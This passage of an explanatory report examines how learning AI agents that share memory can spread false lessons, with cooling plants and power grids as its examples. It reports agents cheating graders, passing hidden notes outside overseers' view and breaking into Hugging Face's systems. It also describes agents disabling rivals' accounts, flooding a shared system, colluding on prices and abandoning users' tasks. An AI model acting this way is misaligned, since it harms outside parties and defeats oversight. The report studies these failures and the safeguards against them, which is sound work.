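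| Model | Did harm on an ordinary task | Did harm on direct request | Did harm on taking over the job |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0% | 90% | 95% |
| DeepSeek-v4-flash | 5% | 40% | 85% |
| GLM-5.3-flash | 0% | 10% | 40% |
| GLM-5.3 | 0% | 20% | 55% |

GLM-5.3 refused or failed to carry out four in five of the direct requests, but it carried out more than half of the jobs it inherited from another agent. Wu and colleagues offer several explanations that fit the data, including that the agent treats its predecessor's plan as already approved.

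The unfinished command seems to account for much of the influence. DeepSeek did no harm when given a quarter, half or three-quarters of the history, but did harm in 85% of cases when given all of it. It often stalled on the shorter histories, so the absence of harm there doesn't show that it recognised the danger. With GLM-5.3-flash, all six harmful outcomes came from the 22 of 60 shortened histories that ended in a complete command.

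The samples are small, and each scenario was run only once. Finding no harm in 20 ordinary tasks is compatible with a true rate of up to about 14%. The experiment also covers only one handover, so it gives a rough value for q in one artificial situation but can't show that R would exceed 1. Still, plant controllers do hand work over, and an agent that restarts in the middle of a procedure may find a command to raise the setpoint in the log, along with its predecessor's confident reasoning.

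### Beliefs that outlast their source

A false belief spreads differently from a harmful goal because an agent can adopt it without intending harm. Banerjee and Moghaddas (2026), in *Coherence-Driven Belief Formation and Population Dynamics of Contagion in LLM Agents*, asked a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, whether it accepted claims such as a temperature forecast for Boston, and told it how many of its ten peers already did. The probability that the model accepted a claim stayed low when only a few peers had accepted it, then rose steeply as more did. A plausible claim needed three endorsements if they came from experts and more than nine if they came from unreliable sources.

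A single value of q is therefore too simple, because the first message may have almost no effect while the fifth changes the decision. This is a problem for a shared memory that counts supporters. If ten controllers copy a lesson from one site and each reports that it worked for an hour, the memory shows eleven supporters, even though all of them ran the same short test.

Banerjee and Moghaddas then connected 30 agents in a network. A borderline claim reached 67% of them on average when neighbours were also linked to each other, and 43% when the same number of links ran at random, because linked neighbours reinforce one another. To test whether a belief could be undone, they added agents permanently committed to it until the whole group accepted it, then gradually removed that pressure. The whole group still accepted the belief after the pressure was gone. The gap between the pressure needed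 to establish a belief and to maintain it was widest for the least plausible claims.

They conclude that a consensus is far harder to remove than to establish. They did not test whether it is also harder to remove than to prevent. The agents also never saw the next day's weather, so nothing ever contradicted them.

Yu and colleagues came closer to comparing prevention with later correction. Their agents exchanged messages, kept private memories, and could search and add to a small simulated web. Some had instructions to promote one of 540 invented claims, while the rest judged the claims for themselves. Up to 96.0% of these honest agents accepted the claims. Acceptance barely dropped after the promoters stopped, because the articles on the web and the agents' memories remained.

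Targeted corrections made after a claim had spread helped more than general precautions given in advance. The best result cut acceptance from 84.4% to 27.8%, and no measure eliminated the false beliefs. The warning in *Mind Viruses* gave near-total protection, but it targeted ideas that ask every reader to copy them into its files, which are easy to recognise by their form. A false fact looks much like a true one, and correcting it takes someone who knows the subject.

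There is also evidence that groups recover. In *Aligned Alone, Misaligned Together*, Magistrali and Shani (2026) had 12 agents decide in pairs whether to escalate or dismiss a security alert, and rewarded them for agreeing. They replaced up to six of the agents with adversaries that always dismissed the alert. After they removed or replaced the adversaries, the group's average behaviour returned to about where it had started, whether the adversaries had been present for 5 rounds or 30. Individual runs still wavered, and all four groups whose adversaries were removed rather than replaced relapsed temporarily.

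Memory probably explains the difference. Magistrali and Shani's agents remembered only their last five meetings, so the adversaries' influence soon dropped out of their memory, while Yu and colleagues' web kept every article. A shared memory for plant controllers would be more like the web, unless its entries expire.

Magistrali and Shani also give a reason not to rely on testing agents one at a time. Two alerts differed only in whether a minor record had arrived. An agent on its own was only about 4 percentage points more likely to dismiss one than the other. In a group, the difference was 28 points in the opposite direction.

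### The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents in parallel to test how well several of its models could find weaknesses in software. It meant to keep the agents apart. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), agents found a way to leave one another notes in an internal software store, and some later broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

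Agents turned their shared environment into a shared memory by leaving notes in it. In May, an agent in a training run left a note asking whether others had a missing file. OpenAI found that such notes usually started as one agent's reminder to itself, which others then noticed. When engineers repaired the store that held the notes in early July, they wiped the notes without understanding what they were, and within days agents had built a new message board.

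Three outside investigators, two from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and one from the research group Redwood Research, examined the agents' conduct at OpenAI's offices. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), found that about 1,200 agents had used the board, posting more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. Of the 533 agents already active on the board when the attack began, over 90% joined, most of them within hours of one agent posting proof that a way in worked. This resembles the case of 50 readers and one entry, except that about nine in ten readers adopted the idea instead of one in five.

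Many of these agents had impossible tasks and were looking for a way to cheat the software that graded them. Several recognised that attacking another company lay outside their task. One reasoned, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Another hesitated for the same reason, then took a fellow agent's "GO" message, which set a six-minute deadline, as authorisation. OpenAI lists agents adopting goals from one another as one of four patterns behind the incident, along with cheating, persistence at impossible tasks and unauthorised communication.

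It is harder to say how much of this was peer influence. Wijk and colleagues had AI agents classify why 100 agents joined in the busiest hour. Of these, 97 wanted information about the grader, 25 had an assignment from another agent, and 21 mentioned helping their peers. The investigators had no time to check these labels closely. Taken at face value, the labels suggest that most of the agents already had a motive and found a target, tools and an excuse on the board. About 95% of the agents also ran on the same internal model, so many might have reached the same decision alone.

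The agents spread a mistaken belief on the board along with the plan. Many already had the answers to their tasks through a shortcut, but they had read a published description of the test, concluded that the grader would reject answers obtained that way, and told newcomers so. OpenAI's grader did not check for this, so the agents could have submitted their answers, and the days they spent on the attack did not improve their scores.

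The agents did correct some errors. When their virtual computers kept restarting, an early theory was that memory was running short, but it lost support once other agents reported restarts without a shortage. Another agent saw two waves of restarts, predicted a third and persuaded others to hurry their plans, but no restart came at the predicted time. The agents could reject the memory theory because counterexamples appeared quickly and in the same place. They could get no such evidence about the grader, because an agent's run ended when it submitted its answer.

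Restraint could also spread between agents. One agent asked on the board whether it could email the owner of a dataset, another vetoed the idea, and the first obeyed. Some agents read the board, called the attack unethical and left. But Wijk and colleagues found that at most six agents considered alerting a person, and none did.

Hugging Face found the intrusion before OpenAI knew that its agents were responsible. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that Hugging Face blamed an autonomous agent system running on an unknown model, and later reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, told Fortune (*OpenAI agents passed secret notes for months*, 2026) that he was "not so surprised" that the agents had worked together, because collaboration between agents is an industry trend. Hugging Face hosts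 spaces where people's agents coordinate through a shared message board.

### Limited for now, or underestimated?

Papadopoulos and colleagues call self-spreading ideas a real but currently limited risk. The ideas took effort to produce and often failed when moved to another model, and agents that had read a few sentences of warning resisted them almost completely. The incident offers some support for this view. OpenAI had run the tests without the safeguards it uses for customers. When it repeated the evaluation with the instructions and surrounding software of its public product, the tendency to compromise infrastructure fell, in the best case by a factor of more than 100.

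In *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, Anderson, a research strategist at the Cooperative AI Foundation, accepts that ideas passed from agent to agent are easy to contain at present. But he is concerned about correlated failure, in which many agents fail in the same way at the same time because they share a model, a memory or an environment. If a widely used file or website contains something that leads one agent astray, it may do the same to thousands of agents that never communicate with each other. Anderson thinks that AI companies and outside evaluators underestimate this risk. He also suggests that bred ideas may have failed to spread in simulations because realistic spread is hard to simulate.

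He is also cautious about the incident, because agents probably found the board only if they were already looking for ways to cheat. They may therefore have been easier to sway than most. This weakens the incident as evidence of contagion, but correlated failure would look like a large group of agents with the same inclination facing the same obstacle.

Anderson's concern seems more relevant to a plant. The warning in *Mind Viruses* works on messages that include a request to be copied. A well-meaning controller wrote the lesson that a higher setpoint is safe, and the memory software copies it without any such request, so an agent watching for suspicious requests would have no reason to hesitate.

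None of these studies involved a plant controller, and some of the causes of the spread would be weaker there. Control agents have steady work, which protected agents in *Mind Viruses*, and few could spend days on a forbidden project. But an operator can set an impossible task without meaning to. A controller ordered to hold water at 21 °C on a humid coast would be stuck much as OpenAI's agents were, and would have a reason to look for what other sites had tried.

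Plants also have instruments, which the agents with weather forecasts lacked. If tower water should cool to 21 °C according to a shared lesson but stops at 31 °C, every site that tries the lesson has evidence against it within the hour. A wrong lesson about pump wear might go unchallenged for months, while more controllers adopt it and each trouble-free week adds supporters.

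## What happens when many learning agents act on the same physical resource?

Plant instruments can quickly expose a false lesson like the one about tower water. Some lessons are harder to catch because they are true for each controller that tests them alone and cause trouble only when many controllers use them at once. Suppose several cooling controllers draw power through one transformer, and each has learned that cutting its own load relieves an overload. If they all cut load at once, they remove far more than necessary. They then detect spare capacity and add back too much load.

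### The arithmetic of a shared overload

Let E be the excess load, meaning the load above the transformer's target. At each step, each of N controllers reads E and cuts its own draw by k times that amount. If the load is below the target, E is negative and the controllers raise their draw by the same rule. Together they change the load by Nk × E, so the next excess is

E(t+1) = E(t) − Nk·E(t) = (1 − Nk)·E(t)

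Each step multiplies the excess by 1 − Nk. The excess shrinks to zero only if this multiplier is between −1 and 1, so Nk must be between 0 and 2. If Nk is at most 1, the excess shrinks smoothly. If Nk is between 1 and 2, the controllers overshoot at each step, but by less each time. If Nk is above 2, each overshoot is larger than the last. The table starts with an excess of 100 kW and sets k at 0.3.

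| Controllers (N) | Multiplier (1 − Nk) | Excess at each step (kW) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.7 | 100, 70, 49, 34, 24 |
| 5 | −0.5 | 100, −50, 25, −12.5, 6.25 |
| 10 | −2 | 100, −200, 400, −800, 1,600 |

All three rows use the same rule, which corrects 30% of an overload and would look cautious in a test with one controller. Real controllers run out of load to switch long before the swings reach 1,600 kW, so ten of them would alternate between full load and almost none. A fixed plant-wide limit could cap those swings but would not remove their cause.

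Delay makes the problem worse. If the controllers act on a reading that is one step old, the equation becomes

E(t+1) = E(t) − Nk·E(t−1)

If the excess changes by a constant factor λ at each step, then λ² − λ + Nk = 0. When Nk is above 1/4, the solutions are complex numbers and the excess swings above and below zero. The size of the swings changes by a factor of √(Nk) per step, so they die out only if Nk is below 1. Five controllers settled without the delay, but their Nk is 1.5, so with the delay their excess goes 100, 100, −50, −200, −125, 175, 363. At k = 0.3, the delay reduces the largest group that settles from six controllers to three. LLM controllers also add delay, and the agent that ran the laboratory heaters took an average of 34 seconds per decision.

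### Learning while the others learn

So far k has been fixed. A controller that is alone on the transformer and learns from its results would settle on k = 1, because correcting the whole excess removes it in one step. That value is right for a lone controller, but if a second controller copies it from shared memory, Nk becomes 2 and the excess flips between 100 and −100 kW indefinitely. With a third, the excess doubles in size at every step.

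The best k for one controller is 1 minus the sum of the others' k values, so it changes whenever another controller learns. Suppose two controllers both start at k = 0. Each concludes that it should correct the whole excess and switches to 1. Each then sees that the other is already correcting the whole excess and switches back to 0. They can repeat this forever, even though each switch is correct given the data the controller had.

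Learning more slowly helps, up to a point. If each of N controllers moves only a fraction a of the way towards its best value in each round, the gap between the group's total correction and the ideal total of 1 is multiplied by 1 − Na. As before, the gap shrinks only if Na is below 2. Two controllers that move halfway reach the ideal total in one round, while ten controllers that move 30% of the way double the gap every round. A learning rate that is safe for one controller may therefore be unsafe for ten.

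These results assume that all the controllers act at the same moment. If ten controllers with k = 0.3 act one after another, each measuring the excess left by the one before, every turn removes 30% of that excess, and after ten turns only 2.8 of the original 100 kW remains. Separate sites often stagger their responses by accident, because they have different equipment and have learned different things. One site might cut its load when the price of electricity passes €150 per megawatt-hour and another only at €400, so they respond at different times as the price rises. If 50 sites adopt the shared lesson "cut load above €200", a price move from €199 to €201 triggers all of them.

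### Thermostats that start at six

Electricity grids depend on this kind of variety. Fifty heat pumps that each draw 10 kW and run half the time use an average of 250 kW in total. If they switch on and off independently, the standard deviation is about 35 kW, so the total rarely passes 350 kW. If they all follow one schedule, the total reaches 500 kW when they run.

Smart thermostats on a shared power grid are a measured example. For a paper in *Applied Energy*, Cornell researchers Zhang and Lee studied data that Ecobee thermostat owners had agreed to share. Utility Dive reported that homes with smart thermostats had high daily peaks in heating demand more often, and that their overall peak demand was also higher. Industrial News described a likely reason. If hundreds of homes keep the default setting and start heating at 6 a.m., demand on the grid peaks at 6:05, about an hour before daylight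 in a New York winter, when there is no solar power to meet it. Zhang and Lee blame "unintended system-level consequences of focusing purely on local energy efficient control".

Zhang does not think this is a serious problem yet, because few homes heat with electric heat pumps, though he expects it to become one as more do. The thermostats shared a factory setting and did not learn from one another, but the effect is much the same as when every controller reads the same lesson from a shared memory.

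### One price signal, a gigawatt of oscillation

The largest measured case comes from the Dutch power grid. Supply and demand on a grid must always match, and the Dutch operator, TenneT, calls on reserve power to close any gap. Companies that trade electricity must also balance their own supply and demand over each 15-minute period or pay for the difference. TenneT's *balancing markets* explains that TenneT publishes imbalance prices in real time and lets a company deliberately go out of balance if that helps the system as a whole. TenneT pays companies for this, which is called passive balancing.

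Tolstrup, Úbeda and Hebb (2026), in *Study on passive balancing and publication of price information*, found that passive balancing can draw on cheap, flexible equipment that cannot take part in the formal reserve market, often before the operator has to activate expensive reserves. They also warned that companies may overcorrect if price signals are unclear or unstable.

In November 2024, TenneT reported that the reserve power it was activating kept oscillating by up to 1 gigawatt, about the output of a large nuclear reactor, because companies were reacting so strongly and quickly to its published data. Lips and Lens (2025), in *Insights from Game Theory into the Impact of Smart Balancing*, quote TenneT's warning that the oscillations "pose a risk to the system stability of the entire continent". TenneT increased its reserves, redesigned the controller that activates them, and limited equipment's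 response speed to 20% of its capacity per minute. A proposed change to the grid code, ACM's *codewijzigingsvoorstel beperking regelsnelheid passief meeregelen* (2025), would require large generating units to apply such a limit. The existing rules only require them to be capable of it.

TenneT also began publishing its data five minutes late instead of two. In the transformer example, a longer delay makes the swings worse unless the controllers also react less. TenneT was counting on companies to react less because they would be less sure that reacting would pay. According to Spectral, an energy technology company, the longer delay was a temporary response to a rise in 15-minute periods in which TenneT had to call on reserves in both directions.

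Lips and Lens used game theory to study why overreaction persists. In their simulation, based on the German grid, a power station fails and leaves a shortfall of 200 megawatts (MW). Two companies can each supply up to 150 MW. If only one reacts, it fills most of the gap and earns a profit g. If both do, they supply 300 MW, overshoot by 100 MW and each make a loss l. Neither knows what the other will do. If the other company reacts with probability p, reacting earns on average

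(1 − p)·g − p·l

This is zero when p = g/(g + l), and neither company can then do better by changing its behaviour. Both react with probability p². Under German pricing rules, if slow equipment starts responding ten minutes after the failure, p is 0.71, so the companies overshoot in half of all cases. If fast equipment responds after one minute, they overshoot in about 15%.

Lips and Lens then had the companies learn from their profits over many rounds. When each company always chose whichever option had paid better so far, one usually ended up reacting every time and the other never, so they almost never overshot. When the companies kept some randomness in their choices, as people and many learning programs do, they still overshot in 14 to 26% of cases on average, depending on the pricing rules, the timing and the speed of the equipment. They had little reason to change, because reacting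 was profitable overall. The risk could also be higher during learning than afterwards. In one run, the chance of overshooting rose above 10% before settling below 5%. Lips and Lens note that a new competitor or a change in the pricing rules could restart the learning phase.

The model has only two companies and measures how often they overshoot, not by how much. Lips and Lens also note that nobody outside the Dutch companies knows how their software decides, so the 1-gigawatt swings are evidence that many parties reacted to one signal, but not necessarily that the software was learning.

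A national price can also lead companies to overload a local cable. *A congestion-dependent imbalance pricing mechanism for regions allowing passive balancing* (2025) simulated part of the Dutch distribution grid, where companies responding to the price caused unexpected peaks in congested areas. Adjusting the price for congestion reduced those peaks, and companies elsewhere kept helping to balance the grid.

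### Two controllers, one water loop

Different kinds of controller can interfere with one another too. In LC-Opt, the simulation of Frontier's cooling system, the tower controller's choices affect the server cabinets and vice versa. Naug and colleagues replaced the fixed rules for each with controllers trained by reinforcement learning. No language model was involved. They scored the tower controller only on the towers' power use and the cabinet controller only on server temperatures.

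They ran the whole experiment twice, once with each of two standard training algorithms, PPO and SAC. The table gives the share of time the servers spent between 20 and 40 °C and the towers' average power use.

| Controllers | PPO: time in range | PPO: tower power | SAC: time in range | SAC: tower power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules for both | 77% | 237 kW | 77% | 237 kW |
| Trained towers, fixed cabinet rule | 79% | 246 kW | 45% | 208 kW |
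| Fixed tower rule, trained cabinets | 77% | 217 kW | 57% | 243 kW |
| Both trained, separate actions | 78% | 218 kW | 79% | 214 kW |
| Both trained, central actions | 90% | 207 kW | 80% | 216 kW |

The tower controller trained with PPO used more power than the rule it replaced, even though its only goal was to save power. Naug and colleagues attribute this to the fixed cabinet rule, which moved the coolant valves aggressively. With SAC, the tower controller cut power by 12%, but the servers were in the safe temperature range only 45% of the time. The controller's score ignored server temperature, so leaving the safe range did not lower it.

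Training both controllers recovered most of the lost performance under SAC. Choosing actions centrally further raised the time in range from 78% to 90% under PPO, but barely helped under SAC. The experiment used one test workload, and Naug and colleagues do not report how much the results vary between runs, so differences of a point or two may not be meaningful.

"Central" here means that one trained network computes the settings for all the cabinets, and another does the same for the towers. All the cabinets therefore follow the same strategy, but each responds mostly to its own temperatures. Unlike the Dutch companies, they do not all react to one signal, so the shared strategy need not contradict the warning about lost variety. The towers are more closely linked, and their network receives the water temperature of every tower when it sets each one.

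A central decision also helps when controllers compete for a fixed supply. The three groups of servers in a cabinet share one flow of coolant, so extra coolant for one leaves less for the others. Naug and colleagues redesigned part of the network so that its shares of the flow always add up to 100%. With PPO, this raised the time in range from 90% to 96%.

All these controllers had finished learning before the test, so the results show that controllers can interfere with one another when their goals are too narrow, but not what would happen if both kept learning during operation.

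### Agents that undo one another's work

The tower controller did not know that it was causing trouble at the cabinets, but LLM agents can notice that something is undoing their work and act against it. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes an experiment in which three copies of the same model each had to rewrite one program on a shared machine in a different programming language. None knew about the others at first. Within four hours, copies of every model tested had assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose. They disabled one another's accounts, ran scripts that repeatedly shut down competing programs, and disguised their own code as another agent's.

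Anthropic ran the experiment 120 times with each model. Agents running on Claude Mythos 5 agreed to a truce in 98% of runs, while most runs with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled. But agents built on the more capable Mythos models often locked the others out before resolving the conflict. In a cooling plant, heat would keep building up until they resolved it. In several runs, Mythos 5 agents settled the dispute by holding a contest between the languages, and the losers gave up the task their users had set them.

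A plant could create the same situation by accident. Suppose one agent has to save energy and another has to protect the pumps, and both can change the same setpoint. Each would see its changes repeatedly overwritten. An agent that can only send setpoints could not disable another's account, but the two could still push the setpoint back and forth all day, or agree on a compromise that no engineer had approved.

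Agents with the same goal can also cause harm by overusing a shared resource. Anthropic had agents submit jobs to a system with limited capacity and gave them no other way to coordinate. To get their own jobs accepted, the agents wrote programs that requested a place 30 times a second. In one run, the system received 2.4 million requests and accepted 117. Any one agent could have sent requests that often without much effect. The equivalent in a plant would be a lesson such as "open the coolant valve fully at the first sign of warming", which stops working when every cabinet on the loop follows it.

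Agents that share a model are especially prone to making the same choice. When Anthropic started 30 agents at once on a game-building project, 18 gave their copy of the code the same name. Anthropic expects agents in the outside world to vary more because they will have different histories and run on different models. But shared memory gives agents more of the same history, which could reduce that variation.

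### Coordinating by vote or through a manager

The ten controllers in the transformer example could remove the excess in one step if each knew that there were ten of them and corrected a tenth of it. If their readings were one step old, correcting a tenth each would leave a permanent swing, and each would have to correct 2.5% of the excess instead to avoid overshooting at all. Controllers that share a strategy can therefore avoid overcorrecting by also sharing information about who is acting.

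*Many Minds, One Path* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes LLMASC, a system in which agents vote on a shared plan. Each agent turns its own readings into a short text, and a language model proposes a plan from it, such as holding steady or switching to another operating mode. All agents adopt the majority's plan, and a controller trained by reinforcement learning turns it into actions. In power grid simulations, all voltages stayed within 5% of their nominal value for the whole run in 75% of tests, compared with 64% for the best system without a language model. In simulations of city traffic lights, waiting times stayed within the limit in 93% of runs, compared with 83%. The language model took about 1.6 seconds to respond, which fits within the grid simulation's five-second steps.

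The grid result is weaker than it looks because it depended on one model, GPT-4o. When Yu, Liu and colleagues tried eight other models, the grid stayed stable in only 62 to 67% of runs, about the same as without a language model. In the traffic-light simulation, some of the gain remained, with 87 to 90% of runs stable. In a third simulation, where walking robots carry a load together, the success rate on the same stability measure fell as the group grew, from 90% with two robots to 72% with nine.

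Voting can also overlook information that only one agent has. In another of Anthropic's experiments, groups of four agents chose between two options. The facts they shared favored the wrong option, but facts held by individual agents favored the right one. Groups of Mythos 5 agents chose correctly about 85% of the time, while groups running on the other models did so only 17 to 36% of the time. A single agent with all the facts was almost always right. If only the tower agent knows that scale has built up inside a tower, the other agents could outvote it.

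Units don't need to vote if one manager sets the direction for all of them. He, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Based Hierarchical Coordinated Control with Continuation-Aware Policy Learning*, had one language model choose the operating modes, while conventional controllers and optimisers handled the details and the hard limits. In one simulation, the model decided every three minutes how strictly to control traffic at eight expressway entrances in Changchun, China. In the other, it set priorities every half hour for a virtual power plant, a group of solar panels, batteries, electric cars and air-conditioning systems run as a single plant.

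The table shows how each version compared with conventional control.

| Who chose the modes | Traffic through the expressway | Cost of the virtual power plant |
|---|---|---|
| Trained Qwen3-8B | 6.6% more | 4.4% less |
| Trained controller without a language model | 3.5% more | 1.9% less |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, untrained for the task | 0.4% more | 2.8% more |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, untrained for the task | 0.1% more | 3.4% more |
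| Qwen3-8B, untrained for the task | 2.1% less | 7.9% more |

Training therefore mattered more than the model's general ability. The small Qwen3-8B went from last place in the table to first after training in simpler simulators. A controller without a language model did slightly better in each of those simulators, but it lost more of its performance when He and colleagues moved it to the more realistic ones used for the table. Using a trained language model instead of a trained controller without one accounted for about 3 points of the gain on the expressway and 2.5 on the power plant.

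The training method also accounted for delayed effects, which had caused the false saving at 35.2 °C. He and colleagues scored each decision over four control intervals, or 12 minutes for traffic and two hours for the power plant. Compared with scoring over a single interval, this raised traffic flow by a further 1.9% and cut costs by a further 2.7%.

In both studies, the agents stopped learning before the test, and one body could see or direct the whole group. Agents with separate owners may not have such a body. *Hierarchical Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Carbon-Aware AI Data Centers* (Lee, Prabawa and colleagues, 2026) proposes a manager agent that divides computing jobs among several data centres on one local grid. The data centres' own agents don't communicate directly with each other. The grid operator keeps the network within its limits and sends them a signal showing how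 carbon-intensive the electricity is at each point on the grid. This design works only if the data centres' operators agree to take their jobs from one manager.

Competing companies could coordinate with less than that. Lips and Lens suggest a communication channel between the companies so that they could take turns reacting to a shortfall. But agents can use the same channel to raise prices. In another of Anthropic's experiments, between three and eight agents sold the same product, and each had to maximise its own profit. With a private channel, they explicitly agreed on minimum prices by the third round. Without one, they used the public listings to match one another's prices to the penny. If battery operators' agents could agree on who responds to a shortfall, they could also agree to hold back until the price rose.

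Anderson expects a similar trade-off in training the agents. Training agents to work for a group may make them quicker to drop their own task for the group's, which makes collusion easier. Training them to resist exploitation by other agents may make them more committed to their own goals, which makes conflicts like the one over the shared program more likely.

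## Which safeguards allow learning without endangering equipment or people?

The most dependable safeguard is a fixed program between the agents and the equipment that limits every action, whatever the agents have learned. This program does not correct false lessons, so a controller that stays under its temperature limit can still waste energy by following one and pass it to 50 other sites. Operators therefore also need to check each lesson, starting when an agent writes it down.

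### Screening a new lesson

In the delayed-temperature example, the software scored a dangerous setpoint after 15 minutes and stored it as safe, although the servers' temperature had gone through only 12% of its eventual change. A simple rule, applied without a language model, could have kept that lesson out by rejecting every temperature lesson whose trial lasted less than three time constants (here six hours, enough for 95% of the change). Like a longer scoring window, this rule works only if someone knows how slowly the plant responds. The software must also record how long each trial lasted.

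*MemGuard* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) instead uses a language model as the judge. The model scores each finished run from 1 to 5 on whether the agent completed the task, whether the evidence is consistent, whether the actions worked and whether the experience would apply elsewhere. MemGuard rescales the scores to between 0 and 1, averages them, and activates a lesson only if the average is at least 0.70 and the judge's confidence is at least 0.60. Otherwise it discards the lesson, keeps it on probation or stores it as a warning. Borderline runs get two extra readings, one focused on evidence and one on risk.

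The scores stay attached to the lesson and affect how often agents retrieve it and which lesson takes precedence when two conflict. On WebArena, a set of simulated websites, Qwen-3.5-Plus completed 44.2% of tasks without memory, 52.0% when the software used the scores only to admit or reject lessons, and 58.4% with the full system. The gain from keeping the scores was smaller for most other combinations of model and test.

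Wang, Dong and colleagues compared about 52,000 of the judge's decisions with the benchmarks' own results and found that it had passed 9.3% of the failed runs. Later checks kept 38 of 60 wrongly accepted lessons out of active memory, but the other 22 got in.

A plant would be harder to judge because MemGuard's judge is given only what the agent could observe, such as error messages and test results. For the false saving, it would be given lower power use and servers at 35.2 °C, and would probably approve. Averaging also hides weaknesses. A run with top marks on three criteria and the lowest for whether its lesson applies elsewhere would still average 0.75, although the disagreement might trigger the extra readings. The desert lesson about tower water could get marks like these.

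Mao and colleagues propose SafeEvolve, a system that screens a skill when an agent writes it and again when another agent retrieves it. One model marks the unsafe parts of a skill, and a second may only delete or narrow them, so the repair can't add anything new. The system also retires skills that go on to cause harm. The repairs sometimes remove steps that later tasks need, so agents complete less useful work.

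### Recording where a lesson came from

A reader can't check much from the sentence "this setpoint is safe" alone. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of methods for tracing agents' evidence, recommends keeping raw observations separate from the facts and inferences drawn from them. A record of where each claim came from is called its provenance. For the false saving, an invented record might look like this.

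| Field | Entry | What a reader can conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Author | Control agent, site 7 | Other sites know whom to ask |
| Length of trial | 15 minutes | Too short for servers with a two-hour time constant |
| Conditions | Cool night, half load | Untested on a hot afternoon or at full load |
| Evidence | Temperature probe 12, power meter 3 | Doubtful if either instrument proves faulty |
| Derived from | Nothing | First-hand, not copied from another site |

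The last field would also stop the software from counting ten copies of one short trial as ten independent successes.

Provenance lets software withdraw a lesson when its evidence fails. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Memories That Outlive Their Reasons*, using simulated assistants that check and publish software. An assistant might record that a library passed its check, then learn weeks later that someone had revoked the security key the library depended on. The notice names only the key, so a search for the library doesn't find it. An assistant that stored facts separately published 62% of the items that had failed for such indirect reasons, even though every record had been true when written.

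The Tether system stores each result with the exact versions of everything it depends on. If any of those fails, the software shows the result as unsettled, and the assistant checks it again. This cut the rate to 0.3% with 37% fewer checks than verifying everything each time. Discarding all stored results after any failure was equally safe but took 32% more checks than Tether.

In a cooling plant, a faulty flow meter would cast doubt on every lesson that relied on it. But Tether's result depends on the software capturing those links. When the assistant learned about dependencies in separate conversations from the checks, Tether's failure rate rose to between 9.4% and 22.1%. Scale can also build up inside a cooling tower without triggering a notice, so lessons about physical equipment would need expiry dates too.

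Strict evidence requirements reject some good lessons. *Memory Is a Derivation* (2026) examined 400 memory entries written by two existing systems. Of the entries whose cited evidence was insufficient, about 60% were supported elsewhere in the earlier record, so a screen that checked only the citations would have rejected them. About a fifth of all the entries had no adequate support anywhere in the record, and language models were inconsistent at rejecting these.

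A cryptographic signature can prove who wrote a lesson, which helps against lessons planted by an attacker. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) describes MemLineage, a system that combines signed records with a gate on sensitive actions. However, signatures would not catch a false lesson from an honest controller, because its signature would be valid.

### Trying a lesson in simulation, then at one site

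A digital twin can remove the delay that misled the controller. Simulating four hours at the new setpoint would show the servers at 42.6 °C before anyone changed the real equipment.

The fixed rules in *From Detection to Action* check that each simulated run reaches a safe state without breaking interlocks, which prevent dangerous combinations of equipment. They also check how long recovery takes, how far the controlled values overshoot, and whether the pumps and valves can move as fast as the plan requires. Runs took 33 to 52 seconds on average, depending on the model and the plant.

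That tests one action in one situation, but a lesson needs tests across the situations in which other agents might use it. Ten outdoor temperatures, five humidity levels and four computing loads make 200 cases. Testing them on a real plant at four hours each would take 33 days, which is why a simulator is useful here.

Lessons also need to be tested together. Suppose one lesson is to slow the fans when the servers are cool, and another is to raise the coolant setpoint at low load. Each may be safe alone, but on a quiet night both would apply and reduce cooling at the same time. *When Self-Evolution Backfires* (2026) found this kind of interference among skills that agents had written for themselves. The paper's full system admitted a new skill only if it improved results alongside the skills already in use. Without that requirement, the share of tasks completed fell by 8 percentage points.

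Errors in the twin carry over into the test results. If the twin always simulates clean towers, every lesson that depends on clean towers will pass. Training the controller in the same twin makes this worse, because the controller may have learned to exploit whatever the simulation gets wrong. *From Detection to Action*, by Vyas, Gill and colleagues, suggests testing against a range of plant behaviour instead of a single best estimate. For the servers, that could mean repeating each run with the final temperature 3 °C higher than the model predicts.

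After simulation, an operator can pilot the lesson at one site and monitor the results before releasing it to others. None of the plant studies described so far tried this, so the argument for it relies on calculation. Suppose a lesson has a 1% chance per day of causing an overheating incident at each site. There is a 74% chance that a 30-day pilot at one site would have no incident. If 50 sites then adopted the lesson, they would have an incident every two days on average. A pilot is therefore useful for finding frequent problems but can easily miss rare ones. It will reveal more problems if the pilot site differs from the one that produced the lesson, such as a coastal site for a lesson learned in the desert.

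A single pilot also can't reveal problems that appear only when several controllers act together. On the shared transformer, a controller that corrects 30% of any overload works well alone, but seven of them make the swings in load grow. Releasing the lesson to five controllers first would produce a visible overshoot that dies away, warning engineers before a wider release.

### Taking a lesson back

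If a released lesson turns out to be wrong, the operator can restore an earlier copy of the memory. The restored memory may contain outdated lessons, for instance about a pump that engineers have since replaced. Deleting only the faulty lesson avoids this, but leaves any lessons derived from it in place.

In one case in *When Self-Evolution Backfires*, an agent wrote a faulty skill for resolving conflicts between versions of a program, and two later skills built on it. After the researchers deleted the original, the two later skills remained and kept failing four of seven related tasks. Removing every skill derived from a faulty one requires a record of which skill came from which, and the paper notes that real systems lack one. A field like Tether's list of dependencies could supply it.

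No change to memory cools the servers. Suppose an engineer discovers the false saving after four hours, with the servers at 42.6 °C, and immediately restores both the old memory and the old setpoint. The servers head back towards 34 °C with the same two-hour time constant:

T(t) = 34 + 8.6e^(−t/2)

They stay above 40 °C for another 44 minutes, which brings the total to almost three hours. The plant therefore needs its own recovery procedure, such as extra cooling or moving work elsewhere, and engineers should test it along with the rollback.

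### Warnings, monitors and variety

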